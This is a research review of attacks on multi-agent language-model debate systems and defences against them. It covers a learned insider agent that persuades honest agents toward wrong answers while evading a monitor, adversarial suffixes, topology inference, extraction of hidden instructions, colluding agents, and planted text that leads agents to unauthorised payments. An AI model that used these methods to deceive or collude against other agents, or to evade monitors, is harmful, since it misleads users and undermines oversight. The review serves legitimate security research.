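The debate tests used MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, many with ten options. Three honest agents and the insider debated for three rounds under the protocol of Du and colleagues, and the honest agents then submitted final answers. Ju and colleagues picked a wrong option at random for each question. The insider always declared that option as its answer, and its policy generated only the argument.

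Without an attack, the honest agents' final answers were right 68.9% of the time. With the insider, this fell to 25.4% across 400 test questions and three seeds. The strongest earlier attack, a persuader called P-RL that Bozdag and colleagues published in 2026, left accuracy at 42.8%. The other earlier attacks left it between 53.5% and 60.1%. The weakest was ToMAP, which Han and colleagues had trained to persuade one listener rather than a group.

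In one question, the agents had to give the sum of the list 1, 2, 3, 4 in Python. The insider wrote out the addition, gave the result as 12 and claimed a consensus on it. An honest agent that had answered 10 endorsed the calculation and switched to 12. The agents' instructions allowed them only one to three sentences of argument before each answer, which leaves little space for checking a sum. Agents that reason at length first may be harder to mislead, but Ju and colleagues report no test of them.

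The group also favoured the attacker, because one of the three honest agents had instructions to prefer other agents' answers to its own. That agent can't explain the whole result, because even if it had ended every debate on a wrong answer, an average of 25.4% would mean that the two neutral agents were right only 38% of the time. Still, a group of three neutral agents would give a fairer estimate of the threat.

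The untrained policy alone lowered accuracy to 61.0%. Accuracy fell to 57.1% after the first ranking stage, 45.4% after the simulated debates and 31.9% after the live ones, and planning lowered it by another 6.5 points. The live stage produced the largest drop of any stage, although the real agents only provided the situations and the simulation still did the ranking. The contribution of the simulated debates is less certain than it looks, because it was measured in a single training run in which the policy was no better after 40 of the 200 iterations than at the start.

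Some of the insider's margin over P-RL comes from the choice of test. Bozdag and colleagues trained P-RL on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while the insider trained on MMLU-Pro. On 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen in training, the two did about equally well, leaving accuracy at 20.4% and 18.9% when both used the simulation to choose among eight messages. On medical exam questions, which were new to both, the insider did clearly better under the same conditions, leaving accuracy at 33.7%, compared with 44.9% for P-RL. Planning with the simulation also helped P-RL, even though it had never trained in the simulation.

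### How many real debates the attack needs

Ju and colleagues estimate that the attack needs about 3,000 logged debates and 3,000 live ones, while P-RL, which trains without a simulation, needs about 52,000 live episodes. Both sides of this comparison need careful interpretation.

The reported attack used a simulation trained on 11,528 debates. A second simulation, trained on 3,000, predicted the next answer almost as well (82.5% against 82.7%), and when it replaced the original in choosing among eight messages, the honest agents' accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. These results make it plausible that 3,000 debates would be enough for the attack, but Ju and colleagues did not test this by training a policy from scratch inside the second simulation.

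Bozdag and colleagues used the 52,000 episodes to train a persuader for a single listener. Ju and colleagues used the published model unchanged, and it needed no debates with the group it attacked. A fair estimate of the saving compares the simulation with training the same policy directly on this group. The reinforcement stage would have taken 6,400 live debates, far fewer than 52,000. The simulation probably saved more in the refinement stage, where it compared about 69,000 candidate messages. A real group answers only the message it receives, so a live comparison would have meant replaying the same moment once for every candidate.

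### Withholding profiles and rewording instructions

An insider might not know how the other agents' instructions make them behave. For the consensus game, Ju and colleagues trained three more simulations, each on 4,000 logged games. One was given the agents' profiles and predicted 70% of moves, close to a ceiling of 72%. Another was given only each agent's seat number, and each profile kept the same seat throughout its training games. It predicted 68% of moves, but this fell to 57% when Ju and colleagues shuffled the profiles between seats, because it had memorised which profile went with which seat.

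The third version trained on shuffled games, so it had to infer each agent's profile from its behaviour. It predicted only 29% of first moves, half the rate of the version with profiles, because it had no earlier behaviour to infer from. Its accuracy was within three points of the ceiling from the second round and within one point from the fourth. When it simulated whole games against an insider that moved at random, though, its agents reached agreement in 54% of them, compared with 41% for the real agents. A policy trained in that simulation might learn to attack a group that is more cooperative than the real one. How much this would weaken the attack is unknown, because Ju and colleagues tested the simulations without profiles only for accuracy.

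Paraphrasing the debate rules in the honest agents' instructions had a small effect. Accuracy under the insider's attack was 28.9% with one paraphrase and 27.6% with the other, compared with 25.4% under the original wording. The paraphrases kept the profiles, the procedure and the reply format, so they show that the attack does not depend on exact phrases. Liu and colleagues kept the instructions fixed throughout, so they offer no comparable evidence for M-Spoiler.

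### Other models, larger groups and new questions

Ju and colleagues tested transfer to other models only in the consensus game. They used the insider trained against simulated Qwen3.5-9B agents and changed the model that ran the honest agents. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement.

| Honest agents' model | No attack | Trained insider | Strongest simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
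| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5 | 20.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 26.9 | 41.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.1 | 28.8 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1 | 75.3 | 73.8 |

The insider was the strongest attack on four of the six models. Ju and colleagues call it ineffective on Gemma, but agreement there still fell by 19 points. Reinforcement learning added nothing, since the policy did no better after that stage than before it. As with M-Spoiler, the damage depends heavily on the partner's model, and neither the model's size nor its ability to agree when undisturbed predicts the damage. Qwen2.5-32B agreed in nearly every undisturbed game but had the largest fall in the table, larger than that of the model on which the simulation was based.

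Larger groups gave little protection in the same game. With four to eight honest agents and 20 rounds, the insider lowered agreement by 24 to 33 points, and the effect did not shrink steadily as the group grew. M-Spoiler's success did fall as Liu and colleagues added copies of Llama 3, but M-Spoiler has a different goal. It has to win a majority, while the insider needs only one holdout because the game requires every honest agent to agree. Ju and colleagues did not vary the size of their debating group.

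The debate experiments also tested the policy on four datasets not used in training. Accuracy fell by 38 to 53 points, compared with 44 on MMLU-Pro. The new questions covered misconceptions, graduate science, logic and medicine, so the policy seems to have learned ways of arguing that do not depend on the subject. All four tests kept the same honest agents, including the one inclined to follow others.

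### Where the insider sits

The insider trained in a group where all the agents exchanged messages with one another. Ju and colleagues then placed it in six arrangements, each with five honest agents and a sixth that was neutral in the control games and malicious in the others. Each game lasted up to 20 rounds.

| Arrangement | Agents the insider reaches | Agreement without attack (%) | With insider (%) |
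|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 5 | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| Ring | 2 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Line, insider in the middle | 2 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Line, insider at the end | 1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Star, insider at the centre | 5 | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| Star, insider at the edge | 1 | 80.4 | 88.1 |

The attack failed from both positions in which the insider had a single neighbour. The failure at the end of a line is weak evidence, because the agents almost never agreed in the control games, so there was almost no agreement for the insider to disrupt. The failure at the edge of the star is more informative, because the honest agents there usually agreed without the insider and agreed slightly more often with it. The central agent's profile kept it near its own position, so it gave the others a stable position to converge on and passed on little of the insider's influence. The result might be quite different with an easily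 led agent at the centre, but Ju and colleagues tested only this profile there.

At the centre of the star, the insider was the only link between the honest agents, so part of its success may come from failing to pass on information that a neutral agent would have shared. The 21-point reduction in the fully connected network also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. It is still plausible that the insider generally needs direct contact with other agents to influence them, which would give an attacker a reason to find out a hidden topology. An insider retrained for each position might need less direct contact.

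### Learned and scripted opponents

With the stubborn agent, the attacker needs the target's model, the correct answer and a set of instructions, but no data from the group. A learned simulation requires transcripts of thousands of debates that show what each agent read and wrote, but the attacker does not need access to the weights of any agent in the group.

M-Spoiler assumes that real partners object much as a copy of the target would. The learned simulation assumes that the group still resembles the one in the logs. The version that memorised seats shows how that assumption can fail without any sign in the training data. But the policy trained in the consensus game kept working on several unfamiliar models, so the simulation need not match the group exactly.

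*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) describes another option for an attacker who can't see the other agents' answers. The attacker generates substitute answers from a varied set of available agents, with different models and instructions, and tunes malicious answers against them. This requires no transcripts and doesn't commit the attacker to one kind of opponent, but it works only if the real agents resemble some of the substitutes.

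The evidence for the learned simulation is more direct, because Ju and colleagues compared it with the real agents reply by reply. Liu and colleagues instead put a real partner model in the stubborn agent's place and measured how often the attack succeeded. But Ju and colleagues' comparison covers only one honest model, Qwen3.5-9B, simulated by closely related models, while M-Spoiler's success rates cover 30 pairs of different models. Nobody knows how well a small model would imitate agents from another developer.

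No experiment directly compares the two kinds of simulation. The closest evidence comes from the untrained small model in the table of predictors, which received the honest agents' instructions but no transcripts and predicted 79.0% of answers. An attacker who knows the instructions can therefore get most of the accuracy without any logs. The remaining few points may still matter a great deal. When Ju and colleagues planned with an even smaller trained model, which predicted 77.8% of answers, about two-thirds of the benefit of planning disappeared. If a model's usefulness for planning depends on its accuracy, the untrained model would do little better than this one.

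To settle the question, someone would have to train one insider among untrained role-playing agents and another in the learned simulation, then test both on the same group. The same could be done for M-Spoiler by replacing the stubborn agent with a model trained on a partner's transcripts. Vicuna would be a good partner because suffixes tuned against a copy of Qwen2 worked so badly on it.

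## What an outsider can infer about hidden connections

Ju and colleagues told their insider how the agents were connected. An attacker without that information would have to infer the topology, and several recent studies have tried this. Most of them attack systems that divide a task among specialist agents rather than systems in which agents debate.

### Does topology change how often an attack succeeds?

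Arif and colleagues' attack works only if the part of a request containing the trigger phrase reaches the one agent with the tampered template. They compared three layouts. In a star, the first agent sends every part directly to a specialist. In a chain, the agents handle the parts in sequence. The third layout branches but has no loops. They ran 50 trials per setting, drawing agents from a pool of 20 roles. The table gives success rates in per cent, first by layout without optimisation and then as the range across layouts with optimisation.

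| Model | Star | Chain | Branching | Optimised: lowest | Optimised: mean | Optimised: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 65 | 100 |

No layout was consistently the safest. The branching one was the easiest to attack with Gemma and the hardest with Mistral, and with 50 trials a 30-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Optimisation widened the gap between layouts from 20–30 points to 60–70, because the lowest attack success rate rose for every model but the highest rose more. Arif and colleagues conclude instead that optimisation narrows the gap.

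The simulated router also makes the gains hard to interpret. If a part of the request concerns the user's account and contains the trigger, it reaches the tampered agent with probability $\alpha+\rho$, capped at 1, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the router sends an account request to that agent without the trigger and $\rho$ is the amount the trigger adds. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, for example, a $\rho$ of 0.5 raises the chance from 30% to 80%. The attacker sets $\rho$ directly in the simulation, but with a real router the trigger phrase would have to produce that increase by itself.

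*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how much knowing the layout helps an attacker. The attacker plants text where an outward-facing agent, such as one that browses the web, will read it. The text must then pass from agent to agent until it reaches one that can run commands. With GPT-4o running the agents, the attack succeeded in an average of 50% of runs across five layouts when the attacker first inferred the layout and planned a route. The average was 11% without that step, when the attacker could only spread the text in all directions.

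The gap probably overstates the value of knowing the topology alone, because the step that recovers the topology also recovers each agent's role. The attacker uses these roles to word the text for every agent on the route, so omitting the step removes both kinds of knowledge.

In both studies, one message has to reach one particular agent. An attacker targeting a debate has to win votes instead, and the topology determines which partners read the target's arguments and how many objections the target reads in return.

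### Recognising agents by how they write

WebWeaver, the method of Xiong and colleagues, uses the agents' writing to predict whether messages pass between each pair of agents. It does not predict the direction of the messages, so a predicted connection between A and C could mean that A reads C's messages, C reads A's, or both.

The attacker, who controls one agent and knows who takes part, trains a classifier on past messages labelled with their senders. The classifier reads a message $m$ and names its most likely sender:

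$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s}P_\theta(s\mid m)$$

In the film review example, C might receive two unsigned replies, one that quotes phrases from the review and one that weighs its overall tone. A classifier trained on earlier messages by A and B could identify who wrote each reply, which would reveal that C is connected to both. It would not reveal whether A and B read each other's messages.

WebWeaver can find such remaining links actively or passively. In the active version, the attacker's agent gets its neighbours to pass on messages they have received, runs the classifier on those messages, and works outwards. If the agents refuse, the attacker adds a suffix tuned with GCG on a local model.

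The passive version fills the gaps with a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct data after random noise has obscured it. Here the data are tables of ones and zeros that record which agents are linked in known layouts. To complete a new table, the model starts from noise and removes a little at each step. After each step, the program restores the links it already knows:

$$x_{t-1}=(1-M)\odot x^{\text{pred}}_{t-1}+M\odot x^{\text{obs}}_{t-1}$$

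Here $M$ is 1 where the attacker knows whether a link exists and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. $x^{\text{obs}}$ contains the known entries with noise added to match the current step, and $x^{\text{pred}}$ is the model's own estimate. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that this samples correctly from the layouts that fit the known links, but the proof conditions on noisy versions of those links instead of their true values, so the sampling is only approximate. The method also depends on the target's layout resembling those in the training data.

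The results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted links that are real) with recall (the share of real links that the method finds). If a system has six links and an attacker predicts five, of which four are real, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. The classifier's F1 score measures how well it identifies senders.

| Type of question | Sender prediction | Links, active version | Links, passive version |
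|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Factual statements | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Stereotypes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The active version missed some links, but every link it reported was real. The classifier mislabels some messages, so combining its predictions over many messages presumably removed the false links. The passive scores are harder to judge because F1 depends on how densely the agents are connected. If half of all pairs were linked, an attacker who guessed that every pair was linked would score 0.67 without reading anything.

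Removing agents' names from the conversation offers little protection against WebWeaver. An earlier method, which asks agents for their neighbours' identities, had almost no success against a filter that removed the names, but WebWeaver still recovered most links. Against Llama Guard, a model that screens requests, the active version of WebWeaver scored between 0.56 and 0.69 with its original request and between 0.72 and 1.00 with the tuned suffix.

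It is less clear how well WebWeaver works on an unfamiliar system. Xiong and colleagues motivate it with the example of a university that collects messages from its own projects in one field, then infers the layout of another university's system in a different field. Their main results don't test this. They describe the training messages as coming from a separate system that the attacker controls in one place, and from the compromised system itself in another. Each log entry names a sender and a receiver, so logs from the compromised system would already list its connections.

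The classifier can also identify only agents whose writing it has seen. In each experiment, all the agents ran on one model but had different roles, so the differences in style came from their instructions. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the agents share task instructions and many are copies of one model, so a classifier would have little to distinguish them by.

### What "black-box" leaves out

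The Communication Inference Attack (CIA) (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not require the attacker to have an agent inside the system. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. The attacker first sends queries that lead the system to include its agents' intermediate outputs in the final answer. The attacker then looks for pairs of outputs whose meanings depend on each other, since an agent that has read another's output tends to build on it.

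Short debates might make dependencies between agents hard to detect. If agents A and B both use the word "brilliant", B may have read A's reply, or both may have read the same review. The attacker has to find a similarity between their replies that the shared question does not explain.

Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusion* that CIA reached an F1 score above 0.87 on undefended systems, a best case they call its "oracle" performance. GPT-5.4 scored above 0.62 when asked to infer the links from the same messages. CIA's score is close to that of WebWeaver's active version on common-sense questions, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally accurate, because the layouts and agents differ and CIA also has to predict each link's direction.

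Liang and colleagues take a simpler approach, asking the agents to describe their own roles and connections in the system's final answer. Another model merges the replies from several attempts, uses the majority answer where they conflict, and fills obvious gaps. In tests with GPT-4o on three software frameworks, the method recovered links with an average F1 of 0.94. It relies on the agents' answers being accurate, and a filter on questions about identity might stop it.

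Several of these studies call their attacker black-box, but they differ in what the attacker gets to see.

| Attack | Access to the system | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver | Controls one agent | Reads what that agent receives and asks for more |
| CIA, as He and colleagues describe it | Sends queries and reads final answers | Has to draw them out through the final answer |
| CIA, as Cheung and colleagues test it | Sends queries and reads final answers | Already has them, in order |
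| Liang and colleagues | Sends queries and reads final answers | Has no access; relies on agents' descriptions |
| Arif and colleagues | Adds text to the request and tampers with one agent's template | Not needed |

Cheung and colleagues define their attacker as seeing only final answers, but then assume that the agents' messages have already leaked by some other route. They attribute the same assumption to earlier work, including that of Liang and colleagues, whose threat model rules out access to messages. The assumption is reasonable for testing a defence because it makes the defender's task harder. But the score of 0.87 therefore measures only how well CIA infers the layout from a complete transcript. An attacker who obtained a complete transcript in half of all attempts would infer the layout far less often than the score suggests.

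### Training on a substitute system

An attacker who cannot see inside the target system can build a substitute and look inside that. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a substitute to train an attack called ReMAS. ReMAS extracts agents' hidden instructions and does not infer topology, but it faces a related obstacle because a coordinator decides which specialist receives a request and may reword the request first.

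ReMAS trains two language models by reinforcement learning. One rewrites a request so that the specialist is more likely to reveal its instructions. The other writes text around the request so that the coordinator passes it, nearly unchanged, to the intended specialist. The training program has access to the coordinator's choice of specialist and the text it forwarded, and it calculates the reward by comparing the specialist's reply with the true hidden instructions. None of this information is available in the tests, where the attacker sends one query and sees only the final response.

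Across seven kinds of specialist, ReMAS's requests reached the intended one in at least 98% of tests, and the attack extracted its instructions in 81% on average. The strongest earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached the intended specialist in 62% of tests and extracted its instructions in 21%. When different models ran the target system, ReMAS still reached the right specialist in at least 99% of tests, but extraction fell to between 48% and 64%. The routing methods it had learned therefore carried over better than its methods for extracting instructions.

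These results show that an attack trained with internal signals can later work without them. How much the signals contributed is unclear, because the reported comparisons include no version of ReMAS trained without them. AutoDAN-Turbo also learned from the training set, but it differs from ReMAS in too many other ways to serve as that control.

The test systems also resembled the training ones. GPT-4o wrote the instructions for both, and the tests used only two coordinators and two sets of instructions per kind of specialist. The hidden instructions were new, but the same 600 starting requests were apparently used for both training and testing. ReMAS is therefore good evidence that a substitute helps when the attacker can build one much like the target, but weaker evidence about systems with an unfamiliar design.

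### Hiding the layout

Two defences from late 2026 try to make an attacker infer the wrong topology. One of them, MIRAGE, by He and colleagues, designs a phantom layout with the same agents but different links. The agents still work over the real links, and the system then prepares a separate version of their outputs for outsiders to see. In that version, it paraphrases text that would reveal a real link and adds text that suggests a phantom one.

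With MIRAGE in place, the attack's F1 score was between 0.39 and 0.52 on four sets of tasks. Two simpler defences, an added instruction and markers that set off the user's input, left it between 0.56 and 0.71. The attack still did better than guessing under MIRAGE. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a real link above an absent one, was 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

He and colleagues describe the loss in task accuracy as minor. They also found that a phantom layout less like the real one hides more but reduces accuracy more. That is surprising if the agents' real work is unaffected, and it suggests that the rewriting sometimes damages the final answer.

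Cheung and colleagues' Illusion is designed to defend against an attacker who already has the real messages and could therefore bypass MIRAGE. It adds links that carry generated messages, which the receiving agents read. It accepts each link only if the system's outputs and accuracy change by no more than a set margin. With Illusion, CIA's F1 score fell from above 0.87 to 0.62, and GPT-5.4's fell from above 0.62 to below 0.38.

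Some of that fall comes from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a system has four real links and Illusion adds three. An attacker who finds all seven has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.57, which gives an F1 of 0.73. That attacker has found every real link but doesn't know which three were added. Cheung and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could filter out the added messages first. Two filters removed so many genuine messages that CIA's score fell further, to about 0.5.

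The loss of accuracy was small. In 16 of 18 combinations of model, layout and task, the tests ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points. In the other two, both star layouts on graduate science questions, accuracy fell by about two points, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a loss that large. Adding three links used around 1,000 more tokens. Adding another three used about 1,000 more again and reduced CIA's score by less than the first three had.

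In one layout, a chain of Llama 3.1 agents, the defence's fake messages even raised accuracy, by 4.4 points on school mathematics and 3.4 on general knowledge. The agents evidently used these messages, so the defence had in effect changed the topology it was protecting.

Neither set of results includes a test against WebWeaver. MIRAGE would probably do little to stop it, because the attacker's agent sits inside the system and reads messages before any rewriting. Illusion might add false neighbours, but the classifier could still correctly identify each message's sender.

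### From an inferred layout to a simulated debate

None of these studies uses an inferred topology to build a better simulated debate. Liang and colleagues come closest, with a numerical model of how planted text spreads over the layout they have inferred. It gives each agent $i$ a value $T_i$ between 0 (unaffected) and 1 (fully affected) and updates it in steps:

$$T_i(t)=T_i(t-1)+\big(1-T_i(t-1)\big)\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\to i}T_j(t-1)\right)^{p}$$

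The sum covers the $n_i$ agents that send messages to agent $i$, and an exponent $p$ above 1 weakens faint influences. If an unaffected agent receives messages from one fully affected agent and one unaffected agent, the average is 0.5, and with $p = 1.4$ the receiving agent's value rises to 0.38.

The attacker uses these values to choose a route. In the mesh, where many cross-links offer alternative routes, this raised success with GPT-4o to 47%, compared with 19% for the shortest route. It made almost no difference in chains, trees and rings, because there was usually only one sensible route. The model predicted fairly well which agents the text would affect most, though it overestimated how much of the text's meaning would survive. The attacker can't use it to tune a suffix, because it generates no replies.

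A simulated debate would need those replies. M-Spoiler always gives its target one objection per round. A real target at the centre of a star might read several, and one at the edge might read only the centre's. An attacker who had inferred the layout could match the number of objections and show each simulated partner only the messages its real counterpart would receive. WebWeaver's output would not be enough for this, because it does not include the direction of each link.

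Researchers could test whether inferring the layout helps an attacker by tuning suffixes in three simulations: one with the true layout, one with the inferred layout and one that connects every agent to every other. They would then try all the suffixes on the same sparsely connected group. If suffixes tuned on the inferred layout worked no better than those tuned on full connection, an attacker would gain nothing from the inference. If suffixes tuned on the true layout worked much better than those tuned on the inferred one, then errors in the inferred links matter, and defences such as MIRAGE and Illusion could weaken this kind of attack as well.

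## How well debate, filters and training resist these attacks

Debate could be a defence on its own, because honest agents can object to a wrong answer. The results on group size leave this open, since M-Spoiler's success fell as copies of an unfamiliar model joined the group but rose when the known model's share of the group stayed the same. *MADBench* tests this more directly by running similar attacks on a debating group and on a single agent. Other studies add a defence to the debate, such as a filter, an instruction or further training.

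### Measuring what debate adds

*MADBench* contains 356 tasks: 200 questions, 100 harmful requests and 56 office, travel and banking errands. Combining them with different attacks gives 3,958 test cases. By default, five agents running GPT-4o debate for one round. Another model then reads their answers and writes the output, and only this model can take actions such as sending money.

The benchmark's attack success rate leaves out tasks that the system gets wrong anyway:

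$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{tasks right without the attack but wrong with it}}{\text{tasks right without the attack}}$$

Suppose a group judges 100 film reviews and gets 80 right. Under attack, it gets 20 of those 80 wrong, so the attack's success rate is 25%.

Some of the 20 errors might have occurred in any second run, because the agents' answers vary. *MADBench* gives a rough idea of how often this happens. When colluding agents had a goal other than causing wrong answers, such as raising running costs, 1.9% to 3.8% of correct answers still turned wrong.

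The amplification factor compares the group with a single agent:

$$\text{amplification factor}=\frac{\text{rate under debate}}{\text{rate for a single agent}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 30% of tasks under debate and 40% with a single agent, the factor is 0.75, and debate has made the attack less effective. If the rates are 15% and 10%, the factor is 1.5, and debate has made the attack more effective. The factor is unreliable when both rates are very low. For example, two published factors, 2.00 and 0.00, are each based on at most two tasks per side.

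### Fewer wrong answers, more unauthorised actions

The table shows percentage rates under debate, with amplification factors in brackets. The first results column shows the success rate defined above. The other two show the share of tasks with any unauthorised read or write when the attacker wanted one. The first two attacks used factual questions and the third used errands.

| Attack | Wrong answer | Unauthorised read | Unauthorised write |
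|---|---|---|---|
| False documents among those the agents search | 60.4 (0.74) | 100 (1.05) | 83.0 (1.41) |
| Text added to a tool's description | 49.1 (0.87) | 100 (1.02) | 58.0 (0.58) |
| Text planted in a file or email | 100 (1.05) | 96.4 (1.93) | 78.6 (1.22) |

Debate cut the success rate of false documents from about 82% against a single agent to 60%. In one test, the documents named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. Three of the five agents repeated the wrong name, two gave the right one, and the deciding model chose the right one because the evidence for it was better. A single agent given the same false documents named the wrong person.

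But the false documents reached only three of the five debating agents, while the single agent had no clean copy to consult, so the factor of 0.74 includes the benefit of two unpoisoned sources. In the test with tools, all the agents shared the same list, and the factor was 0.87, a difference of about four questions. An M-Spoiler suffix in a question that every agent reads is closer to the tool case.

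Most factors for unauthorised actions are above 1. The factor for altered tool descriptions is 0.58, but it could not have exceeded 1 because the single agent took unauthorised actions on every task.

Debate can make an attack more effective, as it did in one banking task. The user asked only for an address update, and the attacker planted text that led the agents to read an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill but only updated the address. In a group of five, two agents initially recommended paying the bill as well. After one round of debate, all five did, and the deciding model sent the money. Agents have to compare conflicting answers to a factual question, but they could add the payment to the address update without choosing between the two, which may explain why they accepted it so readily.

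Some of the unauthorised writes on factual questions probably have little to do with the attack. The measure includes actions that the system would have taken without an attack. In one debate, the deciding model saved its analysis to a file that nobody had asked for. The share of tasks with an unauthorised action was 58%, 60% and 49% with one, two and three colluding agents, so the share did not rise with the number of attackers.

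### How colluders can win without persuading anyone

When three of the five agents colluded on one wrong answer, 28.3% of the system's correct final answers turned wrong, even though only 3.3% of the honest agents that started out right switched.

In the film review example, suppose A and B honestly answer Positive while three colluders answer Negative. Even if A and B never change their answers, the deciding model receives three votes for Negative and two for Positive. If it follows the majority, the attack succeeds.

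The percentages are consistent with 15 of 53 questions and three of 92 honest agents. If those are the counts, at least 12 of the 15 wrong outputs came from debates in which no honest agent switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Honest agents can also become less sure of a right answer without switching. Asked for the highest-grossing film, two of them correctly answered *Avatar* at first, then called the evidence inconclusive. The deciding model chose the colluders' film and cited their majority.

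The colluders would have won every question on which they kept their answer if the system had used a strict majority vote. They won only 28.3%, mostly because the deciding model often gave more weight to the minority's evidence. This makes the deciding model an obvious target, and when the attacker controlled it, every correct answer became wrong.

Colluders also succeeded more often than three attackers who each chose their own wrong answer (11.3%) or told different agents different things (5.7%). The colluders' success rate fell sharply with newer models, to 6.9% with GPT-5 in every role and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra, which is within the background range for GPT-4o. The colluders also ran on the newer models, so some of the improvement may come from those models arguing less willingly or less well for a wrong answer.

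None of these figures measures M-Spoiler. *MADBench* describes no suffix tuned by gradient search, and its colluders follow written instructions to defend a wrong answer. The attack delivered most similarly adds text to the question for every agent to read. It seeks harmful replies rather than wrong labels, and it succeeded on only 2.4% of requests, too few for its factor of 0.88 to mean much. M-Spoiler's two-agent debates also have no deciding model that can overrule the agents. Such a model might reject the target's arguments, which people found unconvincing, but the suffix might also sway it if it reads the question.

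### Filtering improbable text

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a system could reject them before the debate begins. Liu and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity}(x_{1:n})=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Their code rejects inputs with a perplexity of 350 or more.

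Unaltered requests from the default task had perplexities between 5.6 and about 320. Most requests with GCG suffixes exceeded 6,000, while those with AutoDAN's more natural wording ranged from 12 to 270. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 350 would reject most of the GCG requests but accept all the AutoDAN and unaltered ones.

Liu and colleagues do not report attack success with the filter on, but an attacker could avoid it by switching to AutoDAN. In their comparison of search methods, that switch lowered M-Spoiler's success rate only slightly against Llama 2 and Llama 3 and much more against Mistral, and raised it against Guanaco. The filter would therefore protect some groups of agents but barely help others.

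How often the filter would reject ordinary users' inputs is also uncertain. The unaltered requests were short English sentences, while real inputs contain code, tables, misspellings and rare names, and a model will assign a low probability to some of these. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also reject more ordinary inputs.

Input length matters too, because perplexity is an average over all tokens. Suppose a film review has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, and the suffix has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.00005. The combined perplexity is about 630, and the filter rejects the input. If the review has 180 such tokens instead, the perplexity is about 40, and the filter accepts it. A filter that scored short stretches separately would avoid this problem.

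Perplexity filters don't protect against the learned insider, because it writes fluent arguments and adds no suffix. Ju and colleagues had a language model read each debate transcript and try to name the insider. This monitor correctly identified the learned insider in 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% when the insider was P-RL, the strongest earlier persuader. It also accused an agent in 20.5% of debates without an attack, so its accusations would be a poor reason to remove an agent.

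### Asking agents to check their own answers

Liu and colleagues also tested what they call introspection, in which each agent judges whether its answer is correct before the debate starts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for suffixes from Qwen2, first without introspection and then with it.

| Partner | One-turn baseline | M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.7 → 23.5 | 57.6 → 54.2 |
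| Llama 3 | 72.9 → 74.1 | 96.5 → 85.4 |
| Vicuna | 6.6 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 15.0 |
| Qwen2 | 95.8 → 95.8 | 98.6 → 97.9 |
| Mistral | 15.3 → 10.4 | 20.1 → 12.5 |
| Guanaco | 6.9 → 7.7 | 15.3 → 14.7 |

Self-checking lowered M-Spoiler's average success across the six partners from 49.3% to 46.6%. That drop is only slightly larger than the change in the average when the baseline was rerun. The 11-point fall with Llama 3 is well outside the rerun variation for that partner and is probably real. The changes with Llama 2, Guanaco and a second Qwen2 are small enough to be chance.

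The result for two copies of Qwen2 suggests why self-checking does so little. The same model that the suffix misled checks the answer, with the suffix still in its input. The check also happens before any objection, so it cannot stop an agent from yielding to one later.

With Llama 3, self-checking did not reduce the baseline's success, but it cut M-Spoiler's advantage over the baseline from 23.6 to 11.3 points. With Llama 2, the advantage hardly changed. One possible reason is that Llama 3 was less likely to give in to a persistent opponent after confirming its own answer. With Vicuna, the check may have had the opposite effect, leading the model to abandon answers it would otherwise have kept. Transcripts of the checks would show whether either explanation is right.

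### Giving some agents less influence

Another option is to limit how far one agent can move the others. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes agents with a model of opinion dynamics, the mathematics of how members of a group influence one another, and treats the trust between agents as something a defender can adjust. In the simplest models of this kind, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions it has just read and its own:

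$$b_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s confidence in an answer at round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives agent $j$. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose A and B each start with a confidence of 0.15 in Negative, while a suffix keeps C's at 1. If A and B give C a weight of 0.25, their confidence rises to 0.36 after one round and 0.52 after two. If they give C a weight of 0.05, their confidence takes 11 rounds to pass 0.5. Most debates end long before that, so the lower weight would protect the group in practice. But in this model any weight above zero eventually moves A and B to C's opinion, because C never changes its mind, and M-Spoiler tunes its suffix to produce this persistence.

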